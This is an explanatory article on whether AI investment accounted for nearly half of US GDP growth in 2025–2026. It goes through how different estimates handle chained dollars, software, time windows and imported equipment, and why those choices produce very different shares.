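# AI investment as nearly half of US economic growth in 2026

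## The September 2026 claim and how economic growth is measured

AI investment is the money that businesses spend on data centres, the computers and networking equipment inside them, and related software to build and run artificial intelligence. In the United States, this spending has grown so quickly since the end of 2024 that economists now argue over how much of the country's economic growth comes from it. One estimate comes from Christopher Wood, global head of equity strategy at the investment bank Jefferies, who writes a note for investors called GREED & fear. *US Tech Giants’ AI Boom Drives $223 Billion Bond Surge*, published in the Indian newspaper the Free Press Journal on 4 September 2026, reported on the latest edition. In it, Wood put AI investment's share of US real GDP growth at nearly 48% for the four quarters that ended in June 2026. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value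 of all goods and services produced in a country over a period, and "real" GDP leaves out the effect of price changes.

According to the newspaper, the note was mostly about bonds. Wood argued that technology companies were borrowing enough to compete with governments for capital, that the building phase of AI was pushing prices up, and that investors should prefer gold to long-term US government debt. Alongside the 48% figure, he warned that a slowdown in AI spending could expose weaknesses in the economy. The Free Press Journal printed the figure without the calculation behind it. In July, Wood had also warned that cheap Chinese AI models could destroy a great deal of capital in the US stock market, according to IANS's *US AI boom faces threat from cheaper Chinese models* (2026).

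The four quarters in question run from July 2025 to June 2026, so half of the period lies in 2025, and "growth in 2026" is shorthand. When Wood wrote, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which publishes GDP, put growth in those quarters at annual rates of 4.4%, 0.5%, 2.1% and 1.5%, as the run of releases in BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026) shows. Together they make a rise of about 2.1% over the whole period, and more than half of that rise came before the end of 2025. Nearly 48% of 2.1% is about one percentage point. So Wood was crediting AI investment with roughly one point of growth in an economy that grew by roughly two. (BEA has since raised its figures for the two 2026 quarters to 2.5% and 2.2%.)

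### What GDP adds up and what it subtracts

The usual way to build up GDP is to add together everything that buyers spend on final goods and services, by type of buyer:

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

C is household consumption. I is private investment, which the St. Louis Fed's *How Do Imports Affect GDP?* (2018) defines as business spending on newly produced machinery, equipment, tools and buildings, plus purchases of new homes and additions to inventories. G is government spending, X is exports and M is imports. Servers and data centres fall under I, which is a fairly small part of GDP. In the St. Louis Fed's figures for the second quarter of 2018, consumption was $13.88 trillion and private investment was $3.58 trillion, in an economy of about $20.4 trillion. AI investment is only part of private investment, so it can account for a large part of growth only by growing much faster than the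 rest of the economy.

Buying something from abroad doesn't shrink the economy, though the minus sign in front of M often confuses people into thinking it does. C, I and G record what Americans buy, wherever it was made, so they already include imports, and subtracting M takes them back out. The St. Louis Fed illustrates this with an imported car, but the same applies to a server. If a company in Virginia buys a $30,000 server from a factory in Taiwan, statisticians add $30,000 under I and subtract $30,000 under M. US GDP doesn't change, because nobody in the United States made the server. If an American factory assembles the same server from $10,000 of foreign parts and $20,000 of American work and materials, GDP rises by $20,000.

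Anyone who looks only at the I entry will therefore count output from Taiwan or South Korea as American. This matters far more for AI equipment than for most kinds of investment, because American companies import most of their AI equipment.

### Real values, chained dollars and annual rates

Nominal, or current-dollar, GDP uses the prices people paid. In the second quarter of 2026, nominal GDP rose at an annual rate of 8.0% and real GDP at 1.5%, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), the latest release when Wood published. Most of the nominal increase reflected higher prices. Companies report their spending in nominal dollars, but claims like Wood's concern real GDP. Dividing a nominal rise in spending by a real rise in GDP mixes two units and overstates the share when prices are rising.

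Real spending figures are also easy to misread. BEA publishes them in "chained dollars", which it calculates for each category by scaling spending in a reference year by an index of quantity. In a made-up example, businesses spend $100 billion on computers in the reference year and $100 billion again some years later, after prices have halved. They now get twice as many computers, so the chained-dollar figure is $200 billion, even though they spend no more than before. That figure correctly measures growth in quantity, but it is badly off as a measure of how large computer spending is relative to other spending. The index for total GDP updates each category's weight as spending changes, so the chained-dollar parts do not add up to the chained-dollar total outside the reference year.

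In its glossary entry on *chained dollar estimates*, BEA rules out using them to calculate a component's share of GDP or its contribution to growth. An older BEA note gives computers as the main example of a category where these estimates mislead, because computer prices have changed so much relative to other prices. This is a problem for the AI debate because computers are the core of AI investment, and subtracting last year's chained-dollar level from this year's is about the quickest way to get a share of growth from a public table.

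Quarterly figures need one more adjustment before anyone compares them. BEA states most of them at annual rates, meaning the growth a quarter would produce if it continued at the same pace for a year. The formula BEA gives is:

annual rate = ((this quarter's level ÷ last quarter's level)⁴ − 1) × 100

The 3.4% annual growth rate in BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) thus means that GDP rose 0.8% in the quarter itself. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) has since raised the annual rate to 4.3%. BEA also reports most dollar amounts at annual rates, so quarterly spending of "$840 billion a year" means that buyers spent about $210 billion in those three months. Annual rates don't distort a share of growth if both numbers in the division use them. If only one does, the result is wrong by a factor of about four.

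Wood's figure covers four full quarters, which avoids that problem, but it is not a calendar-year figure. BEA distinguishes a four-quarter change, which compares one quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, from a calendar-year change, which compares one full year with the previous full year. Estimates for "2025" and "the year to mid-2026" can differ a good deal even when both use the same method.

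### From a category's growth to its share of growth

Economists measure how much a category matters to growth by its contribution, in percentage points. The simple version of the formula, which Japan's official Economic and Social Research Institute sets out in ESRI's *How to Calculate Contributions to Percent Change in real GDP*, is:

contribution = the category's share of nominal GDP in the previous period × its real growth rate

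A category that makes up 2% of GDP and grows by 40% in a year contributes 0.02 × 40, or 0.8 percentage points, to GDP growth. That is 40% of growth if GDP grew by 2%, but 20% if GDP grew by 4%. The same boom therefore accounts for a larger share of growth when the rest of the economy is weak. A share calculated without subtracting imports is a gross share.

BEA uses a more elaborate formula, which it says avoids the adding-up problem of chained dollars, and publishes the resulting contributions. In the fourth quarter of 2003, consumer spending contributed 2.2 percentage points of a 3.6% rise in real GDP, and BEA explains that GDP would have grown by 1.4% if consumer spending had been flat. The arithmetic is correct, but it holds every other entry in the GDP equation constant. If American companies had bought no extra servers in 2025 and 2026, most of the extra imports would have disappeared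 too, so GDP would have lost much less than the full investment contribution.

### What the money buys, and how much there is

A data centre is a large building full of servers, with the power supply and cooling to keep them running. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a working paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), counts the buildings, the semiconductor chips and the other information technology equipment as data centre investment. The most important chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the heavy calculation, and memory chips. Training one leading language model can take tens of thousands of connected GPUs, and the companies need more for experiments and for inference, which means running finished models for customers.

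AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic buy or lease much of this capacity from hyperscalers, the largest cloud computing companies. The rent a lab pays for servers is a running cost, and the investment enters GDP when the servers' owner buys them.

In *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, the journalist Matthew Klein (2026) counts six listed hyperscalers: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX, which runs its own AI lab. Their combined capital expenditure (capex), meaning spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, reached an annualised $1 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, seven times its level when ChatGPT launched at the end of 2022 and three times its level at the start of 2025. Klein also counts Anthropic and OpenAI as emerging hyperscalers, since both are moving from renting capacity towards building it. Most of the extra money goes to a few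 makers of chips and equipment: Broadcom, Micron and Nvidia in the United States, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix in South Korea, and TSMC in Taiwan.

National statistics give a different total. Klein calculates that business spending on computers, communications equipment and data centre construction was 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3% between 2009 and 2024. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) also gets 2.5%, or roughly $840 billion a year, which is already larger relative to the economy than the telecoms and fibre-optic investment boom of the late 1990s.

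The $840 billion covers every business in the country, but it is lower than the six companies' $1 trillion because their accounts include sites abroad and things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and SpaceX's rockets. The $840 billion is still too high as a measure of AI alone, because it includes ordinary office computers and telephone networks. Goldman Sachs used hyperscalers' capital spending and two cross-checks to estimate 2026 AI investment at just under $600 billion in the United States and about $1 trillion worldwide. Counting only the spending above its old trend would be stricter, and on Klein's averages would give a little under half of the $840 billion.

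GDP counts software as investment, and many definitions of AI investment include it, but Klein finds that business spending on software has kept growing at its pre-ChatGPT pace. A definition that includes all software therefore adds a large category that, unlike the others, shows no visible AI boom. Some of that software is surely AI, but it is impossible to tell how much from the totals.

### Three questions inside one word

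Someone who says that AI investment "drove" growth could be answering any of three questions: how much the spending rose, how much US output rose with it, or how much smaller the economy would be without the boom.

According to Furman, spending on data centres and their equipment in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.3% of GDP above its 2015–2022 trend. Imported equipment made up about one percentage point of that, leaving about 0.3 points of American production.

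It is harder to say how much smaller the economy would be without the boom, because that requires estimating what would have happened instead. Some of the builders and lenders now busy with data centres would have found other work. Interest rates would probably have been a little lower too, which would have helped housing. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the building boom had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or by about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

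The two figures of 0.3 come from different calculations. The first is a simple subtraction. The second accounts for the extra consumer spending that construction wages pay for and for the interest rates that hold back other building. In a year with higher unemployment, the second figure could have been well above the first.

Furman's numbers also can't be compared directly with Wood's. Furman measures how far spending and GDP have moved since mid-2024 from where they would otherwise be, while the 48% is a share of a single year's growth. Still, the gap between 1.3 and 0.3 is wide for figures that describe the same boom using the same accounts, and it doesn't come from a disagreement about the data.

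## Shares calculated from investment totals

Wood had made almost the same claim in January 2026, and that time the press also reported the dollar amounts behind it. The fullest account is ChiniMandi's *AI investment collapse could make US economy vulnerable*, a news agency story on a trade site for the Indian sugar industry. Jefferies counted business spending on information processing equipment, software and data centre construction as AI-related, and compared the rise in that spending with the rise in GDP.

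### The January calculation

In the first three quarters of 2025, real GDP rose by $438 billion, real AI-related investment by $193 billion and real consumption by $268 billion. The shares are simple divisions:

AI-related investment: 193 ÷ 438 = 44%

Household consumption: 268 ÷ 438 = 61%

Open Magazine's *AI Investment Collapse Could Expose US Economy to Shock* carried the same numbers and rounded the 44% up to "nearly half".

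The two shares add up to 105%. GDP also includes housing, other business investment, inventories, government spending, and exports minus imports, which together fell by about $23 billion (438 − 268 − 193), for a share of about −5%. Some of that fall may only reflect that chained dollars don't add up exactly. Someone who hears that AI made up 44% of growth will probably assume that everything else made up 56%, but consumption alone made up 61%.

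The Jefferies note put the growth of AI-related investment at an annualised 19.8%, which amounts to about 14.5% over three quarters (1.198^¾ ≈ 1.145). If that rise was worth $193 billion, Jefferies was counting about $1.33 trillion of spending at the end of 2024. That is more than twice what Goldman Sachs expects the United States to spend on AI in 2026.

BEA data show why the starting amount of $193 billion is so large. Business investment in all information processing equipment and software rose by $191 billion, from $1,308 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $1,499 billion in the third quarter of 2025. These figures come from *Real gross private domestic investment*, on the St. Louis Fed's online database, FRED. The rise is nearly equal to the full $193 billion, and data centre construction presumably supplies the rest.

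Data centre construction adds little because the buildings cost little compared with the equipment inside them. As of July 2025, it was running at about $41 billion a year, less than 5% of private construction outside housing, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025).

So Jefferies counted almost all American business spending on information technology as AI-related investment. That includes Nvidia's chips, but also payroll software, office laptops, telephone equipment and hospital scanners. The method attributes all the growth in that spending to AI, regardless of what the purchases were for.

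### Rebuilding the 48%

The press has not reported the dollar inputs for the September figure, so any account of it has to be a reconstruction. Real GDP was about $23.8 trillion in chained dollars in the second quarter of 2025, and Haver Analytics' *U.S. GDP Increased 1.5% in Q2* (2026) put growth over the following year at 2.1%, or about $500 billion. For AI investment to make up nearly 48% of that growth, it must have risen by about $240 billion.

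BEA's series for equipment and software come reasonably close to that:

- From the second to the fourth quarter of 2025, real investment in information processing equipment rose by about $63 billion, going by the levels and growth rates on FRED and FRED. Software added about $18 billion.
- In the first quarter of 2026, current-dollar spending on the two together jumped from $1,466 billion to $1,562 billion, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment in information processing equipment and software*. If prices were flat, that was a real rise of about $100 billion.
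- That makes about $180 billion in three quarters and leaves about $60 billion for the second quarter of 2026. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) reported that both categories rose again in that quarter.

The reconstruction is therefore consistent with Wood having repeated his January method on newer data, as is a calculation by James Knightley of the Dutch bank ING. Knightley used the same three categories, also without subtracting imports, and found that they accounted for 50.2% of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026. The year-on-year shares he calculated for the last four quarters averaged 46.6%. Bloomberg Economics has also put AI's share of a year's growth at roughly half.

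Such agreement shows that Wood did the arithmetic correctly. It is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because anyone who divides the same BEA series in the same way will get about the same result.

### The rival shares

Other economists have made similar calculations and got very different numbers. In the most quoted one, Jason Furman found that investment in information processing equipment and software was only 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth, as Fortune (2025) reported.

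At the low end, Samuel Tombs and Oliver Allen of the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics credited AI capital spending with nearly a fifth of growth in the year to the end of 2025. Edwards (2026) quotes the figure from a client note in *AI capex and the ‘wealth effect’ from tech stocks*. The share rises to a third when they add spending by households made richer by technology stocks.

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, attributed 65% of growth to AI investment. In Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points over three quarters in which the economy grew by about 2%. For the first quarter of 2026 alone, the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive relayed a figure of 67%, and later reports gave 75%. Coinlive is a weak source, but its number is plausible. Spending on equipment and software rose by about $96 billion that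 quarter, which is 0.3% of GDP, or 1.2 points at an annual rate, close to the 1.34 points Coinlive reported.

| Estimate | Spending counted | Period | GDP growth over the period, not annualised | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | Information processing equipment and software | First half of 2025 | 0.8% | 92% |
| Wood, January 2026 | The same, plus data centre construction | First three quarters of 2025 | 1.9% | 44% |
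| Tombs and Allen | AI capex | Year to the fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.2% | Nearly 20% |
| Coinlive | Software and IT equipment | First quarter of 2026 | 0.5% | 67% (75% in later reports) |
| Wood, September 2026 | AI investment, probably as in January | Year to the second quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | Nearly 48% |
| Knightley | Information processing equipment, software and data centres | Year to the second quarter of 2026 | About 2% | 50.2% |
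| Slok | AI investment, mostly software and computers | Three quarters, probably the first three of 2026 | About 2% | 65% |

These economists' estimates range from under 20% to 92%, mostly because of three choices: whether to calculate the share by dividing chained-dollar figures, whether to count software, and which quarters to include. They use the same national accounts and mostly agree about the AI boom.

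### How chained dollars raise the share

The January figure has a large error in a predictable direction, which shows why BEA warns against using chained dollars this way.

The chained dollars in these series are 2017 dollars. Since 2017, the prices of computers and software have on balance fallen, while most other prices have risen a lot. In the first quarter of 2025, businesses spent $1,311 billion on information processing equipment and software, which was $1,413 billion in chained dollars. GDP was about $30 trillion in current dollars but only about $23.5 trillion in chained dollars. Dividing one chained figure by the other therefore overstates the category's share of the economy. For the end of 2024, it gives a share of 5.6%, when the share in current dollars was about 4%.

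For the three quarters in the January note, the contribution formula (share of nominal GDP times real growth) gives:

0.04 × 14.6 = 0.58 percentage points

GDP grew about 1.9% over the same quarters, so the share of growth was about 31%. The 44% figure is about two fifths too high.

BEA's published contributions lead to the same answer. Computers contributed 0.48, 0.38 and 0.34 points in the three quarters, at annual rates, according to FRED's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product*. FRED lists software's contributions as 0.41 and 0.58 points in the first two quarters. In the third, software grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, which works out to a contribution of a little under 0.1 points. The total is about 2.3 points. Dividing by four to undo the annual rates gives 0.57 points, or 30% of growth. Including communications equipment and the smaller kinds of hardware would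 raise the share by a few percentage points.

Furman's 92% seems to have the same problem. Equipment and software investment rose by $170 billion in chained dollars in the first half of 2025. The National Memo's *Trump's Weak Economy Grew 1.5 Percent In First Half Of 2025* reports that GDP shrank at a 0.6% annual rate in the first quarter and grew at a 3.8% rate in the second. Over the two quarters, GDP rose by about 0.8%, or $185 billion, and 170 divided by 185 is 92%. Furman may have calculated his figure another way, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The contribution formula gives about 66% for the same half-year. That is still a very large share for a category that makes up 4% of the economy, but it means everything else contributed a third of growth rather than almost none.

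Applying the formula to the reconstructed September figure lowers it from 48% to about 34%. The category was 4.4% of nominal GDP in mid-2025. It rose by $240 billion, or about 16% in real terms, so it contributed roughly 0.7 percentage points (0.044 × 16) of the 2.1% growth. This estimate is rough because one of its four quarters is inferred, but "about a third" still describes Wood's categories better than "nearly half", even before accounting for imported equipment.

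### Which spending counts as AI

The national accounts have no entry for AI. Three Federal Reserve Board economists, Paul Soto, Mason Thieu and Jeffrey Allen, say this is one reason AI's effect on growth is so hard to measure, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Anyone who calculates AI's share of growth has to choose existing categories that combine AI spending with other spending.

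Estimates differ in what they count as AI investment. Soto and his colleagues include software, data centres, computing equipment and power infrastructure. In *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth*, written for the St. Louis Fed, Rubinton and Patro (2026) count information processing equipment, software, data centre construction, and research and development, according to the Richmond Fed. ABN AMRO, another Dutch bank, counted only information processing equipment, which it treated as roughly the same as data centre investment. According to ABN AMRO's *US*, growth in the first half of 2025 would have been below 0.5% without that equipment. Furman also removed software and got 0.1%.

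Research and development is a doubtful addition because it also includes drug trials and car design. Power infrastructure is more reasonable to include, but some of it would have been built anyway. Software matters more than either, as the largest single item in most of these definitions. Real software investment was $858 billion in 2025, out of $1,488 billion for equipment and software combined, according to FRED data that include *Real gross domestic product*, so software made up more than half of what Wood and Furman were counting.

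Matthew Klein's finding that software spending has only kept to its pre-ChatGPT trend is a problem for both of them, because it suggests that businesses would have bought much of this software anyway.

The inflation-adjusted figures are less clear-cut. Real software investment grew by 15% in 2022, about 7% in each of the next two years, and 11% in 2025. Growth sped up in 2025 but was still slower than in 2022, which was almost over when ChatGPT came out. If 7% is the normal rate, about $32 billion of the $86 billion rise in 2025 was extra. Growth was also very uneven during 2025, with annual rates of 18.8% and 26.6% in the first two quarters and 3.6% and 4.8% in the last two, according to FRED. Software investment jumped again in the first quarter of 2026, to almost 14% above its level a year earlier, according to FRED's *Real private fixed investment, chained quantity index*.

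This looks like a modest acceleration, and part of it could be an artefact of BEA's first estimates, which use little direct data on software and rely mainly on a "judgmental trend" and employment figures. But companies may also be spending less on ordinary software to pay for AI tools, in which case a steady total would hide a real shift towards AI. Neither possibility justifies counting all software as AI, though leaving it all out would probably also go too far.

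Business investment in computers is easier to attribute to AI. According to FRED, it rose 72% in real terms in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025 and 65% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. AI is the only plausible explanation for growth on that scale, even if some of the computers went to ordinary offices.

Leaving software out cuts the January figure in half. Investment in information processing equipment rose from $530 billion to $629 billion over the three quarters, which is 22% of the rise in GDP by Wood's division and about 18% by the contribution formula. The 18% is close to the "nearly a fifth" that Tombs and Allen found for the full year, or about 0.4 percentage points. BEA puts the contribution of this equipment at 0.37 points in calendar year 2025, up from 0.09 in 2024, in FRED's *Contributions to Percent Change in Real Gross Domestic Product*. Pantheon may have defined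 AI capex differently, so the match could be partly luck. Still, using the contribution formula and removing software is enough to lower the share from 44% to under 20%, even with no disagreement about how much hardware companies bought.

BEA's annual data also support Klein's doubts. Intellectual property products, mainly software and research, contributed 0.31 percentage points to growth in 2025, compared with 0.33 in 2023 and 0.60 in 2022, according to FRED. The 2025 figure is within their usual range, whereas the contribution from equipment quadrupled that year.

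The choice of categories may not always matter much. When Knightley used a stricter definition that counted only computers, related devices and software, the share followed a very similar trend. But that definition still includes all software, the most disputed item. He also concedes that crediting AI with all the growth in such categories is probably too aggressive.

### How the period changes the share

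Furman's 92% and Wood's 44% differ by only one quarter of data. Both count nearly all the same spending from the end of 2024, but Furman's figure runs through June 2025 and Wood's through September.

In the half-year that Furman covered, investment in equipment and software rose by $170 billion and GDP by about $185 billion. In the third quarter, that investment rose by another $21 billion, while GDP rose by about $250 billion. Adding the third quarter cut the investment share of GDP growth by more than half, even though AI-related investment rose during the quarter.

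The share can also swing when AI investment contributes the same amount to growth every quarter. Suppose that contribution is always 0.8 points, at an annual rate. In the third quarter of 2025 the economy grew at 4.4%, so the share would be 0.8 ÷ 4.4, or 18%. In the fourth quarter the economy grew at only 0.5%, so the share would be 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 160%. The share would rise nearly ninefold because the rest of the economy weakened. In a quarter when GDP shrinks, the share is negative and meaningless.

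For this reason, a record AI share of growth can reflect weakness in the rest of the economy more than a change in AI investment. AI's contribution in percentage points is a better guide because it doesn't depend on growth elsewhere. In the example, it is 0.8 points in both quarters.

Comparisons with consumption can mislead in the same way. Fortune's article cites an August 2025 estimate by the firm Renaissance Macro Research that AI data centres had added more to growth that year than consumer spending had, for the first time. In the January note, which covered one more quarter, consumption was well ahead again, at 61% against 44%. Both comparisons are of contributions to growth, not size. Consumption is about two thirds of GDP, but even a category that large can have a small share of growth if it grows slowly for half a year.

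Using a longer period helps, but the share still depends on where the period starts and ends. Coinlive's report also gives an average contribution of 0.9 points, at an annual rate, for software and IT equipment over the five quarters to March 2026. GDP growth averaged about 2% in those quarters, so the share was about 45%. The contribution formula gave only 31% for the first three of those quarters and about 34% for the year to mid-2026. The five-quarter share is higher because spending surged at both ends of the window, in early 2025 (when equipment investment grew at an annual rate of 63%) and in early 2026. A sound method can therefore produce a figure close to Wood's if the analyst picks a favorable window.

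Revisions to GDP also change the denominator. Slok's three quarters are probably the first three of 2026, since BEA's growth rates for those quarters totaled about 2% when it first published the third-quarter figure. BEA later revised third-quarter growth upward, which raises the total to about 2.2%. If the revision left AI investment unchanged, his 1.3 points would be 58% of growth. On the same assumption, Wood's 48% would drop to about 42% with BEA's newer figures for the first half of 2026.

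### What happened to the rest of investment

In the year to mid-2026, AI-related investment accounted for a larger share of growth than private investment as a whole, even though it is only one part of private investment. Total real private investment rose by $141 billion, according to FRED's *Real Gross Private Domestic Investment*. If Wood's categories rose by about $240 billion, all other private investment must have fallen by roughly $100 billion.

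BEA's contributions to growth, which avoid the chained-dollar problem, also show that private investment other than equipment and software shrank, though by much less. According to FRED, all private investment contributed 0.03, 0.40, 1.35 and 0.53 percentage points in the four quarters, at annual rates. Converted from annual rates, these add up to just under 0.6 points, or 27% of growth. The reconstructed contribution of equipment and software was larger, at about 0.7 points.

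The rest includes housing, factories, ordinary machinery and inventories. In the second quarter of 2026, BEA reported falls in inventories and in business construction, with factory construction falling the most. ABN AMRO found that private investment other than information processing equipment was already contracting in the first half of 2025.

A gross share is most useful here. It shows that businesses were spending more on computers and software while cutting back on most other things, and that growth in private investment had come to depend on a narrow group of buyers. It also allows comparisons with earlier booms, because BEA has published the same categories for decades. Advisor Perspectives notes that in the first half of 2025, equipment and software made their largest contribution in decades, roughly matching the late-1990s dotcom boom. Coinlive's figure for early 2026 is about a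 tenth of a point above the previous record, set in 1999.

This doesn't mean that GDP would have grown by half as much without AI, and Furman gave the same warning about his own 92% figure. Dividing one total by another doesn't show whether the AI boom partly caused the falls in other kinds of investment or whether they would have happened anyway.

A gross share also does not subtract imports. This makes little difference for software and buildings, most of which American workers produce, but a large difference for computers, the only category where the AI boom is beyond doubt.

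## Shares calculated after subtracting imports

Suppose American companies spend $100 billion on servers, networking equipment and the buildings that house them, and 75% of the value comes from abroad. The purchase enters the GDP equation twice:

Investment (I): +$100 billion

Imports (M): −$75 billion

Effect on GDP: +$25 billion

Of the $100 billion, $25 billion pays for American production, mostly construction, installation and equipment made in domestic factories. AI's gross share includes the full $100 billion, while its import-adjusted share includes only the $25 billion.

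Growth depends on the import share of the extra spending, which can be well above the average share. Suppose the companies spend $150 billion the following year and put all of the extra $50 billion into servers, 90% of which are imported. Investment rises by $50 billion and imports rise by $45 billion, so US output rises by $5 billion. Using the first year's 75% import share would give $12.5 billion.

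### How much of the equipment comes from abroad

Furman chose the 75% figure for his simulation of the data centre boom. He assumed that imports make up about 90% of spending on computers, 80% of spending on communications equipment and 10% of spending on construction. The overall import share depends on how spending is divided among the three. With $65 billion of computers, $20 billion of communications equipment and $15 billion of construction, imports come to $76 billion out of $100 billion.

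Furman thinks the true share could be higher, and trade data give this some support. The economist Menzie Chinn reported in Econbrowser's *AI Related Imports Flattens Out, Investment Decelerates* (2026) that imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors were running at $730 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026. That is 87% of the $840 billion a year that businesses were spending on computers, communications equipment and data centres a quarter later.

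That is probably too high, because some imported chips end up in cars or phones, or leave the country again inside American exports. The United States exports about $17 billion of computers and chips a month (Knightley, 2026, *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*). Subtracting those exports from the imports lowers the share to about 63%. That is probably too low, because some of the exports are American-made chips unrelated to American data centres. Furman's 75% is in the middle of this range.

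*Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) covers a wider set of goods. Michael Waugh, an adviser at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, had a language model sort more than 18,000 product codes by how closely each relates to building and running AI infrastructure. Imports of AI-related goods grew by 73% between 2023 and 2025, when they reached 23% of all US imports, while imports of everything else grew by 3%. According to the Minneapolis Fed, the rise extends well beyond chips to power equipment, cooling and telecommunications.

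The surge has continued since then, as Klein reported in November 2026, and there is reason to expect it to continue for as long as the boom lasts. Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026) point out in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* that each new generation of equipment is cheaper and more powerful than the last, but companies benefit only if they keep buying.

### Chinn's decomposition for the third quarter of 2026

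Chinn has compared AI investment with AI imports several times. His latest version, Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), uses BEA's second estimate for the third quarter of 2026. He splits the quarter's GDP growth of about 1.1% (4.3% at an annual rate) into the contribution of business investment in computers and software, the negative contribution of imported computers, peripherals and semiconductors, and everything else.

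The two AI contributions roughly cancelled out, so in accounting terms nearly all of the quarter's growth came from the rest of the economy.

Analysts at the firm Euler estimated that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off third-quarter growth, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026). If AI investment added about as much as those imports took away, it accounted for around 35% of the 4.3% growth before subtracting imports and close to zero after.

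Chinn leaves out data centre construction, most of which is American work. He writes in *An AI Boom Reversal* (Econbrowser, 2026) that including it would not change the overall picture, at least up to the end of 2025, when his construction data stop.

Software is a bigger problem, because Chinn's investment series includes it and most of it is also American work. If software spending rose, and equipment and software together only matched the rise in imports, then imports must have risen by more than equipment investment. But buying an imported server can't reduce GDP, so some of those imports must have gone into warehouses, exports, other products, or investment that BEA failed to count, rather than into newly installed computers. Zero is therefore probably too low an estimate of what AI investment added that quarter.

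Chinn's summer version, *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (Econbrowser, 2026), showed the same rough balance in earlier quarters, except the second quarter of 2026.

### Goldman Sachs's estimates

The best-known claim that imports offset AI investment's contribution to growth comes from Goldman Sachs. Its chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025, Gizmodo reported. He said much of the spending adds to the GDP of Taiwan and South Korea instead, in remarks quoted in Tom's Guide's *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year*. His colleague Joseph Briggs suggested that people had felt little need to examine the story of AI-led growth because it was so intuitive.

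Fortune (2025) described a more detailed calculation that Goldman had published in September 2025. Its analysts started with the revenues of companies that supply AI equipment and services, then removed the effect of higher prices, foreign sales of equipment made abroad, and imported inputs. That left $160 billion of American activity since 2022, or about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. The analysts found only $45 billion of it in measured GDP, or about 0.1 points a year.

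A year later, after a further surge in spending, Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026) still put the net contribution to measured growth at about 0.1 points. According to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026), Goldman's Jessica Rindels and David Mericle have also called it an exaggeration to say that AI contributes a great deal to growth or that it crowds out much other activity.

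In November 2026, Goldman forecast that spending on AI-related hardware and intellectual property would reach $1.4 trillion a year by the end of 2027 but add only 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth that year (Reuters, *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027*, 2026).

The $1.4 trillion is total spending, equal to nearly 4% of the economy, but growth depends on how much spending increases. Goldman expects spending to pass $900 billion by the end of 2026, so the increase to $1.4 trillion is nearly $500 billion, or roughly 1.4% of GDP. On that rough comparison, about a seventh of the extra spending would add to US growth.

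The 0.2-point forecast also excludes investment in semiconductors, which Goldman believes official statistics undercount. Including semiconductors raises the forecast to 0.6 points. Presumably, 0.2 points is the better guide to the GDP numbers BEA will publish, while 0.6 points is closer to what Goldman thinks the actual contribution is.

Goldman Sachs also has a narrower measure of AI investment, which it expects to be 1.8% of US GDP in 2026 and 2.5% in 2027.

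### Why some estimates are well above zero

Other economists have subtracted imports and still found a sizeable contribution. Much of the gap comes from how they do the subtraction.

Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, add up the contributions of their AI categories, from software to power facilities. They then subtract net imports (imports minus exports) of computers, peripherals and parts. BEA's trade tables don't separate the computers that businesses install from those that households buy, so the three economists scale the trade figures down with a weight:

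w = capital goods ÷ (capital goods + consumer goods)

The weight is capital goods' share of all US trade in capital and consumer goods, excluding food and cars, and is calculated separately for imports and exports. In a hypothetical quarter with $120 billion of imported capital goods and $80 billion of imported consumer goods, the import weight would be 0.6. The calculation would then subtract 60% of computer imports from investment and ignore the other 40%.

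Axios reported their results, all at annual rates. In the fourth quarter of 2025, the AI categories contributed 0.75 percentage points to growth and net imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, net imports subtracted 0.45 points, and the contribution after imports rose to 0.73, about a third of that quarter's growth as first published.

The weight probably understates how much imports subtract from growth. It reflects the mix of all imported goods, but the recent growth in computer imports has come overwhelmingly from servers for businesses. Soto and his colleagues also leave out chips that enter the country separately, which Chinn includes. Both choices push their estimate above his.

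Knightley's estimate is the most useful comparison for Wood's because it covers the same four quarters. His stricter definition, which excludes the other kinds of equipment, gives a gross share of 44% of growth. Subtracting net imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors lowers it to 36%. He calls this the fairest measure available, and estimates AI's share at about a third after allowing for technology spending unrelated to AI.

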